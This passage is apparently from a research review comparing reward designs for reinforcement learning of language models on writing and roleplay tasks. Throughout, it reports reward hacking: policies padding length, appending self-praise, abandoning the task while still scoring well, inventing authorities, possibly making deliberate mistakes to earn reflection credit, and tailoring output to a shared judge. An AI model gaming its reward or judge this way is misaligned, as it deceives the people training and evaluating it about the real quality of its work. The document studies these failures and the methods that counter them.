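Even the corrected reward missed almost two thirds of them. In one published example, a story about a superhero who defeats villains with insults, the judges had not picked the sentence with the highest corrected score, "The rest of us have feelings too, you know."

On mathematics, the correction raised a Qwen model's average by 1.3 points and a Llama model's by 1.7, about as much as it did in writing. So it may be a better reward than plain confidence in general, rather than a specific fix for trite prose.

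### A confidence reward against a model that judges itself

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a model compares its own answers, and uses a confidence reward as one of several baselines. In this method, Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and judges each of the six possible pairs four times, with the order of the answers swapped in half of the judgements. An answer's reward is based on how many of these comparisons it wins. The model also earns a reward for each judgement that agrees with the overall ranking, so it learns both to write and to judge.

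RLSC, the confidence baseline, improved mathematical performance in earlier work but did not help with the general requests in AlpacaEval 2.0. The first column of the table shows scores corrected for answer length.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.37 | 55.07 | 3,100 |
| RLSC | 52.11 | 51.81 | 2,060 |
| SERL | 59.90 | 69.88 | 3,017 |

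RLSC shortened the answers by a third without improving them. In GPT-4o's comparisons of news summaries, SERL beat RLSC 86.17% of the time but beat the untrained model only 62.83% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that the untrained model would beat RLSC in about 79% of comparisons, so RLSC probably made the summaries worse.

Ou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between sharpening and the variety that open-ended tasks need, but they report no measurement of variety. They ran all the baselines with their authors' recommended settings. For RLSC, those settings came from mathematics, so other settings might have improved its results. They report no RLSC result for open writing, so the paper provides evidence about general requests and summaries, but not about whether RLSC makes stories worse.

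SERL also rewards a form of confidence. A judgement earns credit for matching the model's other judgements, much like majority agreement, so a judge with a stable bias would earn full credit. When the researchers stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge began to favour whichever came second. They also count only pairs of similar length and give more credit to shorter winners. Without this length rule, the average summary grew from around 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few updates.

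### Confidence in somebody else's answer

Another family of rewards keeps the model's probabilities but applies them to a text it did not write. The model first writes out its reasoning, $c$. The training code then computes how probable a reference answer, $y^*$, has become:

$$r(x,c) = \log \pi(y^* \mid x, c)$$

If letter A were the reference for Anna's request, reasoning that led toward a letter built around the teacups would make letter A more probable, while reasoning that led toward expressions of deepest sympathy would not. The reference provides one example of a good answer, which a pure confidence reward lacks. It also prevents the simplest exploits, because the model can't make the reference shorter or more repetitive.

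*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several likelihood-based rewards on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. On short mathematics answers, models trained with any of these rewards did about as well as models trained with a reward for correctness, when the model always chose its most likely token. On long answers, the results differed between rewards.

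Models rewarded with the probability of the reference, rather than its logarithm, learned almost nothing about mathematical proofs. A 300-token reference whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.28 has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so better reasoning raises the reward too little to matter. Log-probability rewards avoid this problem, but models trained with them only matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same references, and did so by nearly eliminating their reasoning. Llama's average reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting.

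Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, models tended to give the reference a higher probability when their reasoning was shorter, which would explain the initial drop in length. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. They cite another group that beat supervised fine-tuning with a related reward after training for about ten times as long. For long answers, Kwiatkowski's group measured the probability of the reference texts, so their results can't show whether the models' answers became better to read.

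### Finding the words that reasoning changes

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to averaging log-probability over all the tokens in a reference. In a long reference, the model's reasoning noticeably changes the probability of only around 2–3% of tokens. In one test, the model had to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper after reading reviewers' comments. The average was higher when the model gave up in its reasoning than when it understood the task, because the better reasoning made a single token, the section number "2", less probable.

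Their method, DRO, gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between samples of reasoning:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\; p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of reference token $j$ after reasoning $i$, limited to a middle range, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that probability across the group. The constant $\omega$ controls how much extra weight variable tokens get. With $\omega = 2$, a token with a standard deviation of 0.4 counts 2.2 times as much as one that never varies. Three such tokens in a reference of 100 would make up 6.4% of the weight instead of 3%.

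The formula for this reward doesn't include the model's own final answer. In the revision task, the model sometimes stopped revising the paragraph and still earned high rewards. Xu and colleagues therefore added rubric gates. For each prompt, the model writes a few yes/no criteria that the reference must satisfy. Training skips a whole group of answers if no answer meets one of the criteria, or if any of the top-scoring quarter meets fewer than 60% of them. Another filter keeps only prompts on which reasoning makes a large difference to the reference.

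The table shows how often each trained model beat the untrained one.

| Reward | Paragraph revision (%) | Medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Rubric score | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| Variance-weighted probability | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| With rubric gates | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| With gates and prompt filter | 63.7 | 57.6 |

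Average log-probability did poorly, which agrees with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding that it adds little on long answers. On revision, the gates helped more than the weighting did. When the researchers added the rubric verdicts to the reward as a score instead of using them as gates, the model again stopped revising. GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answer in a group even when every answer is empty, whereas a gate discards such a group.

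Xu and colleagues acknowledge that bad reasoning could still raise the probability of a good reference, and that their safeguards reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Counting useful second thoughts

In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to creative writing, using datasets that supply a reference for each prompt. They first showed that reasoning can help with this task. When they gave Qwen3-8B the reasoning of three stronger models, its creative writing score on one benchmark rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8.

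Their reward has two parts. The first counts productive reflections, which are reasoning steps that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and make the reference more probable than it was one step earlier. The reward uses this count, $R$, as $\tanh(R/\tau)$, which levels off as $R$ grows. If $\tau$ is 3, three productive reflections give 0.76 and six give 0.96. The second part ranks the answers in a group by how probable the reference is after both the reasoning and the answer. Unlike DRO's main reward, it depends on the model's final answer.

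Jiang and colleagues designed the count to resist hacking. Only the direction of each change matters, so one lucky jump in probability can't dominate, and because the count levels off, a policy has little incentive to reflect endlessly. But a trivial increase earns as much credit as a large one. And because steps that lower the probability aren't penalized, reasoning that contains mistakes and then corrects them can score higher than reasoning that was right from the start. A policy could therefore learn to make mistakes on purpose so that it can correct them.

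Llama-3.1-8B's reported average benchmark score rose from 18.47 to 40.97, with language models judging the writing. That gain includes the effect of fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The researchers built those examples by sampling several continuations at each reflection and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most predictable one. The fine-tuning therefore favours typical reasoning, even though the later reward compares it with a reference.

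### One reference for a task with many good answers

A reference answer brings in human judgement, but only one version of it. The quality of the reference also matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with model-written ones, the win rate on paragraph revision fell from 63.7% to 57.4%. They say that DRO doesn't apply to creative writing without references, and they leave rewards based on several references to future work.

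Even an excellent reference answer can produce misleading rewards when many different answers would be just as good. Suppose a story prompt has three equally good plots, and the reference is equally likely to use any of them. If the model commits to one plot in its reasoning, it might raise that plot's probability to 0.8 and leave the others at 0.1 each. If its reasoning stays vague, each plot has a probability of one third. The average log-probability reward is −1.61 for committing and −1.10 for staying vague, so training would discourage the model from committing. Rewarding plain probability would give both strategies an average of 0.33, but the probability of any long text is close to zero. The lower log-probability reward for committing may be another reason why the models of Kwiatkowski and colleagues nearly stopped reasoning on long answers.

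## How do the three rewards compare, and does ranking answers against each other help?

Each of the three rewards can score a bad letter above a good one, but they fail on different letters, as Anna's four drafts show.

### Four letters, three favourites

The table is a constructed illustration that scores the letters under each reward. The rubric column uses the six-item checklist that letter C satisfies, with each item read literally and weighted equally. The scores in the other two columns are invented, assuming a reward model that overrates warm, padded prose and a language model that predicts stock phrases easily. The numbers in brackets are the advantages GRPO would calculate.

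| Letter | Reward model | Rubric score | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain and specific | 1.2 (+0.59) | 0.50 (−0.28) | −2.4 (−1.08) |
| B, praises itself | 1.6 (+1.31) | 0.67 (+0.28) | −1.7 (+0.08) |
| C, complete but stiff | 0.5 (−0.68) | 1.00 (+1.39) | −2.1 (−0.58) |
| D, stock phrases | 0.2 (−1.22) | 0.17 (−1.39) | −0.8 (+1.58) |

Each reward ranks a different bad letter first, ahead of letter A, and two of the three would make letter A less likely. Letter A loses marks on the checklist because it doesn't use Martin's name, mention grief or tell Ruth that she needn't reply. When the three advantages are added together, letter B wins with a total of +1.67.

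The next table sets the rewards side by side, using the failures that earlier experiments found.

| | Reward model | Rubric and LLM judge | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How likely labellers would be to choose the answer | How many listed criteria the judge accepts | How probable the model finds its own words |
| What it misses | Faults in answers unlike any that people compared, and habits repeated across answers | Anything the list omits, such as coldness | Whether the text is true, apt or interesting |
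| First visible symptom | Longer answers, self-praise, or one word turning up everywhere | Longer answers that cover more and claim to meet the request | A sudden change in length, or repeated phrases |
| Cheapest check | Count lengths, openings and common words across a batch | Ask a judge without the rubric to compare new answers with the starting model's | Plot length and entropy, and run a comparison with random rewards |

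None of these checks needs human labels, but they are better at finding crude faults than subtle ones. Counting words and phrases would expose a policy that always ends with self-praise, but probably not one whose letters have slowly become as stiff as letter C.

### A yes/no judge against a reward model

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared two of the rewards directly in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write short Chinese greetings for festivals and for occasions such as buying a car.

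One reward came from a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to about 6,300 pairs of greetings. Four language-model agents chose the winners. One argued for a greeting, one argued against it, a third gave a verdict and a fourth reviewed the verdict. The other reward came from an LLM judge that scored each greeting 1 or 0. The researchers had another model write bad greetings that were hard to spot, and they revised the judge's instructions when the judge missed one or misjudged a greeting of known quality.

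Trained human raters then scored the greetings from 1 to 3 on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. A greeting counted as acceptable if its weighted average was at least 2.

| Training | Acceptable, common requests (%) | Acceptable, other requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| LLM judge | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
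| Fine-tuning, then LLM judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better reward, but its lead is only 0.4 points on common requests and 1.2 on the others. The two runs also started from different models. When both rewards were used to train the fine-tuned model, the reward model gave slightly better results.

Two other findings support the judge more strongly. Training with the reward model never converged without fine-tuning first, though the paper doesn't explain why. The raters' average marks also separated the two leading models more clearly than the acceptance rates did. For creativity, the raters gave the judge-trained model an average of 2.65 out of 3, and gave 2.42 to the model trained with fine-tuning and the reward model.

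A yes/no reward gives less and less information as the policy improves, because more groups of answers get identical rewards. In groups of eight greetings, only about 1% of groups get identical rewards when 58% of greetings pass, but two thirds do when 95% pass. This may not matter much for a greeting of a sentence or two, which only needs to be acceptable, but an acceptable story can still have a lot of room to improve.

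Language models chose the winning greetings, so the experiment compares two forms of AI feedback. It doesn't show how well the judge would do against a reward model trained on human choices.

### Fixed rubrics against evolving ones

The way a judge applies its criteria can matter as much as the criteria. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored the same pieces of writing in several ways. Pieces with invented statistics or authorities averaged 0.96 when the judge used a checklist, 0.71 when it gave graded marks and 0.42 when it deducted points for flaws. There were only 20 such pieces, but the differences are large. They limit the conclusion in the title of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), because a judge using a checklist can be good at finding what is missing from an answer and still give high marks to invented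 facts.

The EvoRS method therefore allows every part of the reward to change during training. Every five steps, an agent built on GPT-5.4 reads recent answers and their scores and looks for a failure. It proposes several repairs to the criteria, the scoring or the way scores are combined. It then tests them all on the same recent answers and adopts the best one, or keeps the current reward if none helps. In one training run on writing, answers full of unfilled placeholders and word-count labels were earning high rewards, so the agent added a check that multiplies the reward by a number below one when it finds such text.

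Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 944 writing requests and, separately, on 5,000 roleplay prompts, in which the model speaks as a character. They compared their method with two kinds of fixed rubric and two in which only the criteria change. Three frontier models scored the quality of the results from 0 to 100.

The researchers also measured a hack rate. For writing, this is the share of answers that claim invented authority, assert their own quality or perfect one visible feature at the expense of the rest. For roleplay, it is the rate per turn of padding with generic drama. They fixed these categories before comparing the methods and hid them from the agent.

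| Reward | Writing quality | Writing hack rate (%) | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hack rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric for the whole task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Pairwise comparison, new criteria for each pair | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
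| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

Every reward except EvoRS raised the hack rate on both tasks and lowered the quality of roleplay. Counts of repeated sentences support the judges' verdict on roleplay. These sentences made up 7.0% of the dialogues from the untrained model, 15.8% after training with a fixed rubric for each prompt, and 1.1% after training with EvoRS.

The result for writing is much weaker. Against the model trained with a fixed rubric for each prompt, EvoRS won on 502 requests, lost on 463 and tied on 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

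Li and colleagues also tried using EvoRS's final reward, unchanged, from the first step. Roleplay quality was 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the reward changed during training. Updating the reward along the way therefore worked better than starting with a thorough one, perhaps because a repair works best just as the policy starts to exploit a flaw. When the agent could change only the criteria, roleplay quality was 61.2.

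Part of EvoRS's gain may come from using a stronger model to design its rewards. It used GPT-5.4, while the two methods with changing criteria used a much smaller model for that job.

None of the studies described so far tests all three rewards on the same subjective task with human readers. The comparisons above leave out self-confidence rewards.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

A judge that can't decide whether a letter deserves a 7 or an 8 may still be able to tell which of two letters is better. Writing-Zero's pairwise reward relied on this, comparing each answer with one other from its group. A fuller version compares every pair and rewards an answer with the share of the others that it beats:

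$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ and 0 otherwise. *ArenaRL* (2026) starts from a finished ranking instead. It gives the best answer rank 0 and sets the reward to

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1}$$

If the comparisons put the answers in a consistent order, the two formulas give the same rewards. Four letters then get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

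Ranking removes the ties that build up during training. Li and colleagues used a checklist to score answers from the start and end of a run with fixed rubrics, and the share of groups in which every answer got the same score rose from 19% to 53% over 120 steps. A complete ranking always separates the answers, but individual comparisons can still produce ties when they form a cycle, such as A beating C, C beating D and D beating A.

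Ranking also handles drift in the judge's scoring scale during training. GRPO already cancels a judge's general tendency to score answers too high, but it can't recover differences that are lost when the judge scores every answer near the top of the scale. A ranking stays the same as long as the judge can still order the answers.

The drawback of ranking is that it discards the size of the differences between answers. Four equally good letters get the same set of advantages as one masterpiece and three failures, so a judge's slight preference for longer letters can push the policy towards length as much as a strong preference would.

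Ranking also doesn't change which qualities the judge rewards. Ranking the letters by the reward-model scores in the first table gives letter B an advantage of 1.34, almost the same as the 1.31 it had before. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the pairwise method produced the lowest roleplay quality, and length limits cut off 37.4% of its responses, compared with 8.4% for the untrained model. Comparing answers can also introduce a bias, as when SERL's judge began to favour whichever answer came second.

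### Every pair, a fixed ladder or a buffer

Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. Scoring each answer separately takes only $G$ calls to the judge.

An alternative is *Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026), which ranks a few reference answers of varying quality before training begins. It then compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. Using several comparisons reduces the effect of any single mistake by the judge, and keeping the references fixed makes scores comparable throughout training. The method outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models.

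Scoring answers against a fixed set of ranked references can bring ties back, however. With four references, there are only five possible scores, so any group of eight answers must contain ties. Once the policy beats every reference, all its answers get the top score.

*RankBuffer* (2026) keeps a list of earlier answers for each prompt, ordered by quality and starting with four. The judge places each new answer in a gap between two entries or at either end of the list. If several answers land in the same gap, the judge ranks them against each other in one further call. Answers that extend the range or fall in a crowded gap may join the list, and entries that no longer help to separate new answers are dropped. Over four passes through the data, the average list grew to about 7.5 answers.

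The paper tested this on Qwen3-8B with eight answers per prompt. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of general requests and writing.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls (thousands) | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks | 53.1 | 31 | 25 |
| Every pair in the group | 57.7 | 104 | 201 |
| ArenaRL's knockout tournament | 57.5 | 101 | 155 |
| Seven fixed reference answers | 51.6 | 219 | 201 |
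| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37 | 89 |
| RankBuffer without ranking inside gaps | 54.3 | 31 | 74 |

RankBuffer performed almost as well as the best ranking method with about a third as many judge calls. It still used three and a half times as many tokens as scoring each answer separately, because the judge has to read the list on every call. The token count for comparing answers with seven fixed references is probably a mistake, since it is identical to the count for comparing every pair, even though the fixed references required twice as many calls.

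In the last row, where answers in the same gap tied and received the same reward, RankBuffer's lead over separate marks shrank from 4.2 points to 1.3.

Comparing answers with fixed references did worse than marking each answer separately, which conflicts with the success of *Tournament Style RL*. The choice of references may explain this. They came from an older public dataset, and in RankBuffer's lists the policy's answers moved above them during training. A policy that beats nearly all its references gets little information from them. But freezing RankBuffer's list after the first pass lowered the average by 2.3 points when the list began with answers from the dataset, and raised it by 1.2 points when the list began with the policy's own answers.

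Differences of a point may mean little. The paper tested two methods that compare every pair; the first scored 57.7 and the second 56.4.

### Ranking with a growing rubric

Motwani and colleagues' method, Rubric Curriculum RL, combines ranking with a rubric that grows during training. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time. Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

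The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained models on one criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point is meant to change the target before the policy overfits to the old one.

The researchers also tested ranking and the growing rubric separately, using Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.2 compared the stories with those of the starting model.

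| Reward | Stories preferred to the starting model's (%) | Improvement on HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate marks | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Fixed rubric, ranking | 69.6 | not reported |
| Growing rubric, separate marks | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Growing rubric, ranking | 73.9 | 14.6 |

Ranking produced most of the improvement on stories, and the growing rubric didn't help without it. For medical answers, most of the improvement came from the growing rubric, and ranking added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, but not whether a plot is clear. If so, ranking would help most on tasks where taste matters.

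The order in which criteria were added to the rubric also affected the win rate. Three other orders gave 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. All three were above the 69.6% for ranking with a fixed rubric, but they differed by up to 7.1 points, more than the 4.3 points the growing rubric added in the main run.

With eight answers and 13 criteria, the method's final stage needs 364 comparisons per prompt. Motwani and colleagues propose replacing the comparison of every pair with a tournament that matches answers of similar standing, which would need far fewer comparisons.

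### Adding checks to a score for style

Some requirements of a writing task can be checked objectively, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model for writing quality, trained on 200,000 human choices, with a language model that checks these requirements. The checker passes an answer only if it meets all of them.

A simple average of the two scores can still reward a well-written answer that breaks the rules. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from every answer that fails, and makes it large enough to push them all below the group's average:

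$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

$n$ is the number of answers, $k$ is the number that fail, $r_{\max}$ is the highest writing score among those that fail, and $\gamma$ is the smallest permitted gap below the new average. The formula accounts for the penalty also lowering the average. If every answer fails, the denominator is zero, so the method discards the group.

Suppose Anna had asked for the letter alone, with no commentary. Letter B breaks that rule because it includes self-praise after the signature. With the reward-model scores from the first table and $\gamma = 0.1$, the penalty is 1.1. Letter B drops from 1.6 to 0.5, the average becomes 0.6, and letter A comes first. The check works because the self-praise is easy to identify, but no similar check would lower a letter's score for being cold.

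Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with each reward. Claude models assessed the writing, and the last column is a test of checkable instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | Wins against chosen reference answers (%) | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.14 | 3.9 | 83.4 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 80.4 |
| Constraint checks only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 82.8 |
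| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4 | 84.0 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6 | 86.7 |

The writing score alone improved the prose but made the model worse at following instructions. Its answers also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, the familiar padding of a reward model. The constraint checks alone made the writing worse than before training. (The paper's text gives 6.35 on WritingBench for the writing score alone, while its table gives 7.05.)

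RLMR did better than a simple average on all three tests, but only partly because of the penalty. RLMR also drops groups in which every writing score is very high or very low. Without this and the related filtering, it scored 7.34 on WritingBench and had a win rate of 9.3%.

### When judges mark the work of judges

Most of these results share a weakness, which is that a language model supplies the reward and the same model or another one judges whether training worked. If both favor the same kinds of writing, a policy that has learned to score well with the first will also do well with the second, whether or not people would prefer its writing.

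RankBuffer is the extreme case because it used one model, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the judge both in training and on all four benchmarks. The policy's score on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 31% to 83%. The rise could come from better answers or from answers adapted to that judge, and the experiment included no human readers. The ranking methods may have gained more from the shared judge than the other methods did, since some of the benchmarks also compare answers in pairs.

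Using several judges helps to expose the problem. On writing, training with Li and colleagues' fixed rubrics for each prompt seems to raise the model's score by 1.7 points, averaged over three judges. But the score rose from 60.6 to 63.5 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and fell from 49.8 to 49.4 under GPT-5.6-Terra. EvoRS scored highest under all three judges, though under GPT-5.6-Terra it was only 0.2 points above the untrained model.

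Even a single judge can rank two models differently depending on whether it compares their answers directly or scores them separately. Claude Opus 4.5 chose stories from Motwani and colleagues' trained model over the starting model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons. When it scored the stories separately against a rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the starting model (40.0 against 40.8).

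Judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. Li and colleagues had three language models rank groups of four answers, and the models' rankings agreed on 84% of pairs. On 20 groups that people also ranked, the models' combined ranking matched the human one on 71% of pairs. The human sample is small, but shared preferences among language models would produce such a gap. Human labels matched those of two auditing models on about 90% of 60 answers, which supports the hack-rate measurements. The researchers report no human ratings of the final models' quality.

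The existing human evaluations are mostly encouraging, but few compare one reward with another. For Motwani and colleagues, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the starting model, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with about 38% if each had chosen independently at the same overall rate, so they largely agreed about which stories were better. Only GPT-5.2, not the annotators, compared the new method with a fixed rubric, and it chose the new method 71.4% of the time.

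Liao and colleagues asked people to compare rewards on 200 writing requests. RLMR won 45.5% of the comparisons with the writing score alone and 33.5% of those with the simple average. The rest include both ties and losses, so 33.5% could be a clear lead or a narrow one. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. In *Tournament Style RL*, people also preferred the new method when they compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them.

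The distortion was small for the greetings that Wei and colleagues studied. The judge used in training accepted 96.6% of the trained model's greetings for common requests, and human raters accepted 95.0%. But a greeting is short and conventional, and gives a policy far fewer ways to exploit a judge than a story does.
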